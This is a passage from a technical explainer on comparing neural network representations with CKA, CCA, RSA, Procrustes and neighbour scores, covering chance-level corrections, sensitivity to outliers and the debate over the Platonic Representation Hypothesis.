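| CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 | Same linearly readable information |
| Regression of X on Y | yes | yes | in Y only | 1 | Y contains X's information |
| Procrustes | yes | if normalised | no | 0.6 | Distance claim |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.22 | Distance claim, mainly for directions with large variance |
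| Kernel CKA | yes | if σ follows the median distance | no | 0.23 to 0.91 | Distance claim, mainly for near pairs |
| RSA, Spearman | yes | yes | no | 0.5 | Order claim |
| RSA, Pearson | yes | yes | no | −0.38 | Distances match up to scale and an added constant |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 1 | yes | yes | no | 0 | Neighbour claim |

The RSA rows assume Euclidean distances. None of these scores can support a use claim.

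Pearson correlation ignores an added constant, as its row in the table notes, so it can be perfect even when the distance claim fails. In the taxonomy of *animal*, *dog*, *salmon* and *eagle*, Nava and Wyart's fitted curve gives distances of 1.67 and 1.90 where the intended ones are 1 and 2, yet their Pearson correlation with the intended distances is exactly 1. The cosine c between the two lists of distances does not ignore an added constant. Here c is 0.967, and the stress of 0.25 from the previous section is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$.

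Two papers can also use the same name for different scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns the Procrustes distance into a similarity by dividing it by the size of Y and subtracting the result from 1. On this example, this formula gives 0.11 instead of 0.6.

### Why Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA

Before 2019, CCA and its variants were popular for comparing neural networks. CCA ignores invertible linear maps, and a good argument for doing so is that these maps need not change a network's outputs. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any score that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same result for all representations whose n rows are linearly independent. The rows can be linearly independent once the number of coordinates d reaches n.

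This happens because an invertible linear map can send any n independent vectors to any other n independent vectors. With centred columns, n − 1 dimensions are enough, so if the four items above had three coordinates instead of two, CCA would be 1 for almost any pair of arrangements. A layer with 4,096 coordinates, tested on 1,000 sentences, would almost always get a perfect CCA score against a table of random numbers. Regression without a penalty or held-out inputs has the same problem. Chance can inflate scores even when d is well below n.

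Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the amount of variation along each direction is informative. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random seeds tend to share their largest directions of variation. CCA ignores the amount of variation, so agreement along the smallest directions would raise its score as much as agreement along the largest.

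"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tests the scores on ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design, trained from different seeds. For each layer of one network, a score picks the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked correctly 99.3% of the time, regression 45.4%, and CCA with squared correlations 10.6%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Two variants of CCA that give less weight to minor directions reached at most 15.1%. Leaving out the denominator of CKA lowered its accuracy to 22.2%.

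The same test on Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, was much less decisive because every score passed it. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should match best, which is reasonable for networks with the same design. Passing it shows only that CKA can tell layers apart, not how high CKA has to be before two models can be said to share a concept.

### How the measures are related

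CKA and RSA are closely related, though they look like different methods, partly because machine-learning researchers favour CKA and neuroscientists favour RSA. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that one version of RSA becomes linear CKA after a single extra step. This version takes the cosine between two tables of squared Euclidean distances, and the extra step is to subtract the row and column means from each table first. The subtraction turns the squared distances into centred inner products, up to a factor of −2. The same step produces the matrix B in the test for Euclidean distances.

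In the example, centring the tables of squared distances lowers their cosine from 0.65 to 0.22. Distances are never negative, so two uncentred tables have a fairly high cosine even if the representations have little in common. Williams gives a case with three points in the plane where linear CKA is 0 but the uncentred score is about 1/3, and shows that no arrangement of three points in the plane gives a lower uncentred score. The equivalence doesn't cover RSA with Spearman correlation.

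Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect CKA and CCA to what a linear readout can extract. Choose a target z, a number for each input, such as an animal's weight. Fit one set of weights w that predicts z from X and another set v that predicts it from Y, with a penalty on large weights. Then measure the overlap between the two sets of predictions. Averaged over random targets and normalised, the overlap is exactly linear CKA:

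$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\langle Xw, Yv\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_z\|Xw\|^2\ \mathbb{E}_z\|Yv\|^2}}$$

If the penalty is on the size of the predictions instead of the weights, the same average gives CCA with squared correlations. This explains the gap between 0.22 and 1 in the example. When large weights are penalized, a readout of "animal or vehicle" is nine times as strong from X as from Y, and a readout of size is nine times as strong from Y as from X. Both readouts work equally well from either model when large weights are not penalized.

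The result assumes targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Most such targets don't correspond to any concept, so CKA averages over many arbitrary tasks and may be high even when the two representations disagree on the task that matters. A copy of X without its size coordinate would still have a CKA of 0.99 with X. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could use a fixed target instead. For example, a researcher could test directly whether two models both separate animals from vehicles.

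They also proved that Procrustes distance is stricter than this average over readouts. If the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations is small, their readouts must agree closely on average. The reverse holds only when the differences between the two representations are concentrated in a few directions. Procrustes is stricter in what a near-perfect match guarantees, but its score can still be the higher number. In *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023), CKA differs by a factor of two or three (2.7 in the example) from a score equivalent to Procrustes similarity. Each shared direction contributes the product of its two variances to CKA, but only the square root of that product to Procrustes similarity. A CKA of 0.6 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.6 therefore don't indicate the same degree of agreement.

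CKA is a cosine, so one minus CKA is not a metric, for the same reason that one minus the cosine between two vectors is not. A model that records only kind, one that records kind and size equally, and one that records only size correspond exactly to the vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in the earlier example. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) avoids the problem by using the angle, arccos(CKA). Anyone who clusters models or draws a map of them should use the angle or the Procrustes distance.

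### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true similarity of two large models, so researchers test similarity measures on networks they have deliberately made similar or different. The broadest such test, *ReSi* by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), runs 24 measures on 14 types of network and seven datasets of images, text and graphs.

Two of its six tests compare networks that differ only in their random seed, and check whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. For three others, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of networks differently and checked whether a measure rates two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. The groups differed in how many training labels were random, how far the networks could rely on a planted shortcut that gave away the label, or how much the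 training data had been altered to make the networks robust. The last test checks whether a measure rates layers of the same network as less similar the further apart they are.

No measure did best throughout. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. For images, the best was Jaccard similarity, a close relative of the mutual neighbour score that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different neighbours in the two lists combined. (If two lists of ten have five neighbours in common, the mutual score is 0.5 and Jaccard similarity is 0.33.)

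Even the top-ranked measure can miss an important difference. On BERT models trained to classify film reviews, CKA scored only 0.38 at separating models by their reliance on the shortcut, where 1 means perfect separation. The three neighbour-based measures scored 0.64. On one set of image classifiers, CKA and 11 of the other 23 measures scored 1.00 on the same kind of test. Small changes in preparation also affected the scores. At detecting random labels in those BERT models, Procrustes comparison scored 0.86 without rescaling the tables to the same size and 0.49 with rescaling.

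*ReSi* is good evidence against trusting one similarity score everywhere. It is less informative about concepts, because none of its tests checks whether two models group things under the same ideas, and all except the layer test use only the last hidden layer. According to the summary of related 2024 work by Hayne and colleagues in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026), common similarity measures can correspond more closely to the information a linear readout could extract than to the information the network actually uses.

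### Correcting for scale and copies

Ignoring all linear maps discards too much, but CKA and RSA scores may change because of differences that don't affect what a network does. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) considered a broad class of weight changes that leave the output the same for every input. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that these changes can affect the hidden vectors in only three ways: by rescaling a feature, duplicating it, or adding a feature that has no net effect on the output. Together, these effects were enough to make the similarity tables of two networks nearly uncorrelated, even though the networks computed exactly the same function.

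Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, work out how far copies alone can lower CKA. Take two uncorrelated features of equal size. One network has M copies of the first feature and one of the second, and another has one copy of the first and M of the second. The next layer divides its weights among the copies, so both networks give the same output. Their linear CKA is

$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

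which is 0.8 for two copies and 0.2 for ten. Nine copies give 0.22, the same as the elephant example, because nine copies of a feature contribute as much to the inner products as one copy stretched by 3.

Yamins and Nayebi propose two corrections. The simpler one finds the features that the function needs, scales each to length 1 and counts it once. In the example, both models would then have one unit of kind and one of size, so the corrected CKA and RSA would both be 1. The other keeps some features more important than others. In one version, a feature's importance is its magnitude multiplied by the magnitude of its outgoing weights. Making a feature three times as large while dividing its outgoing weights by three doesn't change that product. Theiss and colleagues had already shown that choosing the weights with the smallest norm can make the geometry unique in this way.

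Under certain conditions, Yamins and Nayebi prove that the corrected scores equal 1 when an exact linear map relates the two networks at two successive layers. The scores approach 1 as the errors of those maps shrink. The main conditions are:

- The layers use one of two standard nonlinear functions, ReLU or softplus.
- The task makes real use of each feature that counts.
- No feature is redundant after the reduction.
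- The weights don't fall in a set of exceptional cases, which has zero volume but which training could in principle favour.

In Transformers, individual features can be matched inside the attention and feed-forward parts of each block, but not in the residual stream, the running vector to which every block adds its output. Many studies of language models take their vectors from the residual stream, so this correction doesn't directly apply to them. It also can't restore features that the electrodes missed in brain recordings.

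The theory predicts that, among networks that perform well on hard tasks, regression with a penalty will follow behaviour more closely than uncorrected RSA or CKA. Bo and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the comparison including many networks with random filters and poor performance, and they leave a direct test of the prediction to future work.

Whether to correct for the scale of features and for duplicate copies of them depends on the claim. If the claim is that two networks compute the same thing from the same features, scale and copies don't matter, and the correction removes their effect. If the claim is about the distances themselves, the correction would remove a difference that matters. For example, a search engine that ranks by distance will rank results differently if one feature is three times as large.

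### Does the choice change conclusions?

The choice of measure matters more when the candidates are similar. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* found that RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes ranked 27 representations in much the same order, but much of that agreement came from the wide gap between trained models and controls. When only the 16 trained and spectral representations remained, agreement fell markedly, and CKA moved some models up the ranking and others down. In brain recordings of people looking at scenes, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that Pearson and Spearman RSA gave nearly identical maps, with a correlation of 0.99 between regions' scores. CKA's correlation with Pearson RSA was 0.91. The elephant example, where the measures disagree on the sign, is therefore an extreme case, but researchers who compare two similar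 models shouldn't rely on the scores agreeing.

### Choose by the claim

Choose a score that ignores the changes that would leave the claim true and reacts to those that would make it false.

Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling a representation preserves the ratios between its distances, but stretching it unevenly does not. Normalised Procrustes similarity and linear CKA are therefore suitable for claims about distances, and Procrustes is safer if directions with little variance matter. A claim about the order of distances depends only on their ranking, so Spearman RSA is suitable. For claims about neighbours, the mutual neighbour score is appropriate, with k equal to the number of neighbours the application will use. RSA and the neighbour score should also use the application's own distance, which for text is often cosine. If the claim is only that one model contains another's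 information, regression tested on held-out inputs is enough. A claim about how the information is used requires an experiment such as stitching, which feeds one model's vectors into the later layers of another.

For any score, researchers should report the distance, correlation, bandwidth, k and rescaling they used, and check whether a few unusual inputs produced the result. A second score with different invariances is often worth the small extra effort. In the elephant example, a CKA of 0.22 and a CCA of 1 together show that both models record kind and size but give them very different weight. The CKA alone might suggest that the models have little in common.

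## Find out what score chance alone would give

In the elephant example, four items are too few for a CKA of 0.22 or a CCA of 1 to be evidence of anything. We can check this by keeping model X fixed and assigning model Y's four vectors to the items in all 24 possible orders. CKA is 0.11 in eight of the orders, and 0.01, 0.22, 0.99 and 1 in four orders each. The average is 0.41, so the correct pairing scores lower than the average random one. CCA is 1 in a third of the orders. The coordinates show that both models record kind and size, but neither score could have established this.

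More inputs reduce the problem, but models with thousands of coordinates need a great many inputs before it becomes small.

### Why unrelated representations look alike

CKA compares two tables of inner products, each of which includes every vector's inner product with itself. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so these diagonal entries are much larger than the rest. Two such tables look alike because every item is most similar to itself in both.

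To find the size of the effect, fill two tables, each with n rows and d columns, with independent standard normal numbers. Every entry of $Y^\top X$ is a sum of n products that average zero, and its square averages n. There are d² entries, so the numerator of CKA averages nd². In $X^\top X$, the squares of the d diagonal entries average n² + 2n, and the squares of the other d(d − 1) entries average n. The total is nd(n + d + 1), and the same holds for Y, so

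$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d+1)} = \frac{d}{n+d+1}$$

Two tables of random numbers with d = 4,096 and n = 1,024 have a CKA of 0.80. With 100 inputs the CKA would be 0.98, and lowering it to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs.

Because real embeddings effectively use fewer dimensions, their chance level is lower. Averaged over every possible shuffle of the rows, linear CKA is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad D_X = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

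where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$. D is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and d if it is spread evenly over all of them. In the elephant example, D is 1.22 for both models and n − 1 is 3, which gives the average of 0.41. Two layers with 4,096 coordinates but a D of only 50 would average 0.05 on 1,024 inputs.

The inflation persists even when two models have something in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that for Gaussian vectors with a shared component, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however small that component is. In this setting the measured score is roughly c + (1 − c)t, where c is the chance level and t is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give. If c is 0.80, scores range from about 0.80 for unrelated models to 1 for identical ones, and a pair with a true CKA of 0.25 scores about 0.85.

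The mutual neighbour score has a much lower chance level, which doesn't depend on width. If Y's k neighbours for an item are chosen at random from the other n − 1 items, each of X's k neighbours has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among them. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Hubs don't change this average, but they increase the variation around it, because a shuffle that happens to match a hub in X with a hub in Y creates many shared neighbours at once.

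RSA also starts near zero, since a correlation subtracts the average distance from each list. Procrustes similarity rises with width, as CKA does.

### The best of a thousand layer pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models to compare, so they often compare all of them and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of passing a significance test by luck, about 51 would pass.

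The expected maximum score grows slowly with the number of layer pairs. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 1,024 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 144 (two 12-layer models) is about 2.6. Scores from adjacent layers are correlated, which weakens the effect. But larger models tend to be both deeper and wider, so chance alone can make similarity scores rise with model size.

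With 1,024 inputs, picking the best of 1,024 pairs raises the neighbour score's chance level only slightly, from 0.010 to about 0.013. This estimate assumes that the items behave independently, in which case the score's standard deviation under shuffling is about 0.001.

### Shuffle the rows

Instead of relying on formulas, one can measure the chance level directly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by a team at the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Basel, sets out a procedure that works for any similarity score:

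1. Compute the number you intend to report, such as the highest CKA over all layer pairs.
2. Put the inputs in a random order and rearrange the rows of the second model to match. Use the same order for all its layers, so that the layers stay as correlated with each other as they really are.
3. Recompute the number from step 1, including the search for the best layer pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
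5. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, that is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real score, or zero if s is below τ.

The rescaling in step 6 keeps a perfect score at 1 and undoes most of the compression in the scores. If the threshold is 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, divided by one plus the number of shuffles. With 500 shuffles, it can't go below about 0.002.

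Step 3 is easy to get wrong. The team found that correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result. Shuffling adds little computation because it only relabels inner products already in memory. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA.

The procedure assumes that the inputs are exchangeable: if the models were unrelated, every pairing of rows would be equally likely. This assumption fails when the inputs come in groups. Suppose the test set has ten photographs of each of 100 bird species. Shuffling individual photographs breaks up the species, so any two models that can recognise a species will score above the threshold, even if their representations have nothing else in common.

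The remedy is to restrict the shuffles. Moving whole species, with their ten photographs kept together, tests whether the models agree on how species relate to each other. Shuffling photographs only within each species tests whether the models agree about individual photographs of the same species. With four species, there are only 24 possible orders of whole species, so the p-value from that shuffle cannot fall below 1/24, or about 0.04.

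Beating the shuffled scores shows only that the two models' distances are related. Both models may be responding to something trivial, such as the length of a caption. The agreement may also not come from learning, because random projections roughly preserve distances, so two untrained networks given the same photographs can agree far more than chance would predict. Running the same comparison on untrained copies of the models shows how much they agree without training.

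### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA corrects for chance similarity without shuffling. It leaves out each item's inner product with itself, which is the source of that similarity, and adjusts the centring to match. Its scores range from −1 to 1 and average about zero for unrelated data.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how much this can matter for brain data, where there are often far more measurements than images. They compared two image classifiers with recordings from people viewing the same photographs. With magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, ordinary CKA was just as high after they shuffled which recording went with which photograph. With functional MRI, it was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than the shuffled one. Debiased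 CKA was near zero for all the shuffled data. For the correct pairings, it was slightly positive with MRI and showed no similarity with MEG. A researcher who reported only ordinary CKA, without a shuffled control, could have concluded that the classifiers matched both kinds of recording.

The EPFL team found that their shuffle-based correction closely matches debiased CKA for a single pair of layers. Debiasing is simpler in that case, but it gives no p-value and doesn't correct for choosing the best layer pair.

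### Noise and the amount of training data

Shuffling accounts for the number of test inputs but not for the amount or quality of the training data, which affects how similar two networks really are. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate samples of the same noisy task. They measured similarity by how well an item's nearest neighbour in one network predicts closeness in the other.

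For a two-layer linear network, they derived the similarity from a correlation ρ between what the two copies learn. Let S be the ratio of signal variance to noise variance, and α the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions:

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S + \frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\ \ (\alpha>1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha S}{S + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\ \ (\alpha<1)$$

With equal signal and noise (S = 1), ρ is 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls to 0.09 at α = 1.1, then rises to 0.50 at α = 2 and 0.91 at α = 11. It is lowest at α = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including the noise. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in nonlinear networks trained on real datasets, and the networks that generalised better were not always more alike.

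Two models can have dissimilar vectors because their training data was noisy or scarce, even if the task would have led both to learn the same concepts from better data.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The chance level became central to a dispute about whether AI models are converging on one way of representing the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they are. The title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real objects. In the paper's analogy, photographs and text are shadows of the same world, so as models improve, those trained on either should come to represent that world in the same way. One reason the paper gives is that fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so capable models have fewer ways to differ.

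Researchers gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then computed the mutual neighbour score with k = 10. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another.

Huh and colleagues write in their abstract that models "measure distance between datapoints in a more and more alike way", but the neighbour score can support only a claim about which datapoints are neighbours, not the distances between them.

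### The recalibration

The EPFL team repeated the experiment on 204 pairs, made up of 12 language models and 17 vision models. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. For Gaussian vectors, the chance level of CKA would then range from 0.16 to 0.89, so a rise with model size was to be expected even without any convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability, before and after the shuffled correction:

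| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The team proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis instead: models converge on which items are near which, but not on the overall geometry.

The neighbour result is solid, partly because chance contributes only about 0.01 to that score, which leaves little to correct. The CKA result is less clear. A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it isn't zero, and the 204 pairs are far from independent because they all draw on the same 12 language models. CKA also stayed significantly above chance for every pair. The correction therefore removes most of the evidence that global similarity grows with capability, but it doesn't show that the similarity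 is absent.

The team also concluded that the distances between neighbours differ across models, because kernel CKA with a very narrow bandwidth (σ = 0.1) fell to about zero after correction. This is weak evidence because the raw scores were close to 1, as they would be for almost any two models at such a narrow bandwidth. The test would therefore probably miss similar distances even if they existed.

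### How near is a neighbour?

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbour result. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for each item's neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

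A score of 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level, which is below one in a million for a collection that size. The models' agreement is real but coarse. In a small collection, the nearest item to a photograph of a car may be whatever other car is there, and both models will find it. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased k with the size of the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%, or 150,000 items out of 15 million, the score stayed stable.

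Koepke and colleagues tested whether language models fail to match vision models' closest neighbours because captions leave out details such as pose. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. By then, Spearman RSA between vision and language models was only 51–58% of its value between two vision models. Linear CKA reached 83–92%, which is more evidence that the two kinds of model share a good deal of rough global structure. The order claim is only partly true across images and text, and missing detail in the captions doesn't seem to be the main reason.

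They also tested whether newer language models continue the 2024 trend. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

The trend also depends on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) tested 21 language models, including newer ones, and found that neighbour score correlated with general knowledge at 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and at 0.66 on a dataset with careful human-written descriptions. The 0.66 figure was the same before and after the shuffled correction. Neighbour score had no significant correlation with scores on a mathematics benchmark. These comparisons used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they support convergence on coarse neighbourhoods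 but do not test Koepke and colleagues' point about fine detail.

### The original authors' response

Huh and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply to either critique. The EPFL team contacted them before publication. Maria Brbić, who leads the lab, called their response "very constructive" in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026). Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, for engaging openly with their disagreements.

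Isola had explained his general position a few months earlier in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). He finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not, because "the endeavor of science is to find the universals". Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave* who has advised three of the four original authors, thinks the differences are more informative. They disagree partly about what to study, but the differences matter more to someone deciding whether to trust a particular distance, since a single important exception can make that distance misleading.

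### Spanning trees

The EPFL comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores the sizes of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences by adding a global score that ignores the sizes of distances.

Their score is the share of links that appear in both models' minimum spanning trees. Each tree connects all the items by linking the closest pair first, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that earlier links already connect. A tree of n items has n − 1 links. Chance alone would give an average score of 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 items.

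All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance, and the score generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that models converge on global relations as well as local ones.

However, the tree reflects global structure less than it might seem to, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. The tree score also had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the ordinary neighbour score across the 204 pairs, so it adds little independent evidence. Scoring only the long links that join separate clusters would be a better test of the global claim.

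You and colleagues then required the models to agree on distances too. After putting both models' distances on a common scale, they weighted each shared neighbour or link by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where τ is now a tolerance. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. The neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its value at these three tolerances, and the tree score kept slightly less.

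The fall to 5.8% is less dramatic than it looks, because a tolerance of 0.01 requires distances to agree to within about 1%. All three percentages are roughly what one would get if the distances to shared neighbours differed by about 17% on average, with small differences more common than large ones. Whether 17% is good agreement depends on how much the distances themselves vary. In high dimensions they may vary so little that unrelated models would agree just as closely.

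The trend with model size is better evidence. As You and colleagues tightened the tolerance, similarity rose significantly less with model size, for both neighbours and tree links. More capable models agree more about which items are close, but there is much less evidence that they also agree more about how close those items are.

A theoretical result supports the stronger claim for models trained differently. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting the vector of one view of an input from the vector of another. The paper proves that if two kinds of data depict the same world, and the training pairs connect the same states of it, separately trained models reach the same representation up to a rotation, so the distance claim would be true. Photographs and captions meet that condition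 only loosely. Still, a text encoder with 109 million parameters trained this way aligned with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did, so next-word prediction may be an inefficient way to reach a shared representation.

### Compare with a ceiling as well

Even a score far above chance is hard to interpret without an example of high similarity. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* provides several for the neighbour score with k = 10 and 1,024 items. On two datasets with good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored about 0.5. CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to place images near their captions, scored below the separately trained pairs, although a newer model of that type scored above those pairs.

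CLIP's result is a reason not to use the neighbour score as a general measure of how well two spaces match. CLIP is trained to place each image near its own caption, while the score depends on whether images that are near each other have captions that are near each other. A score of 0.3 is about thirty times the chance level and about 60% of what two models trained on the same kind of data achieve.

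## Look for a few directions or points that drive the score

A similarity score can be far above chance even if it depends almost entirely on one direction, or on one input out of thousands. Linear CKA is especially prone to this because it compares inner products. Each direction contributes to the inner products in proportion to its variance, and linear CKA then squares those contributions.

Suppose we copy a representation but replace the variation along one of its principal components (its directions of greatest variation) with random noise of the same size. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along component i, and let k be the component we replace. With many inputs, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, show that the copy's similarity to the original is

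$$\text{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{Procrustes} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Suppose one feature accounts for 50% of the variance, another for 5%, and 45 more for 1% each. Replacing the 5% feature with noise leaves CKA at 0.99 and Procrustes similarity at 0.95. Replacing the 50% feature instead lowers CKA to 0.03 and Procrustes similarity to 0.50. Two models that share only the 50% feature would have a CKA of 0.97.

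### Moving some of the points

An input that lies very far from the others creates a high-variance direction of its own, so a few extreme points can also control the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far CKA can fall. Take a centred table X and leave a set S, containing a share ρ of the points, where it is. Move all the other points by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, the linear CKA between the original table and the altered one approaches

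$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2 \text{ over } X}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{D}$$

where D is the effective dimension of X, the same quantity that sets CKA's chance level.

After a long move, almost all the variation in the altered table is between the points that moved and the points that stayed, so CKA depends on how strongly the original table separated those two groups. The first factor is small when few points stay. The second is close to zero if S is a random sample of the data, and larger if S was already a cluster away from the centre. The third comes from CKA's denominator, which is smaller when the same total variance is spread over more directions.

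If a tenth of the points stay in place, the squared-mean ratio is 0.05 and the effective dimension is 16, the limit is 0.111 × 0.05 × 4, or about 0.02. Yet 82% of the pairs are as far apart as before, because both points moved or neither did. The network's output can also stay the same, because the next layer computes the same thing from both tables if its weights are at right angles to the direction of the move.

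The theorem also covers moving a single point. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 16 and a point that starts at a typical distance from the mean, CKA approaches 4/9,999, or about 0.0004, as the point moves farther away. But the point has to move a long way to get close to that limit, since the same algebra gives a CKA of about 0.7 when it has moved 50 times the typical distance and 0.24 at 100 times.

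Davari and colleagues tested this on two clouds of 10,000 random points, each filling one of two side-by-side cubes in 1,000 dimensions. They moved one cloud away without changing its shape. Linear CKA between the original and new arrangements quickly fell below 0.2, and the theorem's limit for this case is 0.11. Kernel CKA also fell, except at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, which is too narrow to be informative.

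They then took the last hidden layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and moved one class's vectors in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered versions dropped to nearly zero, although one linear classifier could still label both with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's vector far enough also drastically lowered CKA.

Whether these low scores are errors depends on the claim. A CKA near zero is badly misleading if the claim is that a linear classifier can separate the same classes in both tables. But if the claim is that the distances match, the score should fall when one cloud moves away from the other, because the distances between them change. Some nearest neighbours also change in the two-cloud experiment. In 1,000 dimensions, the original gap between the cubes is small compared with the distances inside them,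 so roughly a third of the points start with their nearest neighbour in the other cloud. The low score is harder to justify when only a single point moves, because that point belongs to only 0.02% of the pairs among 10,000 inputs.

### Changing the CKA map on purpose

Researchers often infer how a network is organised from a CKA map, a grid that shows the CKA between every two layers. Davari and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further to keep its original outputs while matching a CKA map of their choice. The network started with 85.9% accuracy. They could make all its layers look alike in the map (85.5% accuracy), all look different (85.4%), or only the first and last layers look alike (85.4%). They also produced maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

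The researchers did not specify how the network should change its vectors to make all its layers look alike. When they plotted the last hidden layer afterward, part of one class had moved away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

These changes took deliberate effort, and Davari and colleagues say they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA in general. They note that some of these changes may never occur in many applications. They urge particular caution when the training procedure is unknown, as it often is for downloaded models.

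Some networks develop extreme points without any such effort. Large image classifiers often have long runs of layers with very high CKA between them, which show up as a block on the map. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the blocks to a small group of images that share simple visual statistics and dominate the first principal component. A block therefore doesn't show that all the inputs pass through those layers unchanged. The images responsible can also differ between training runs.

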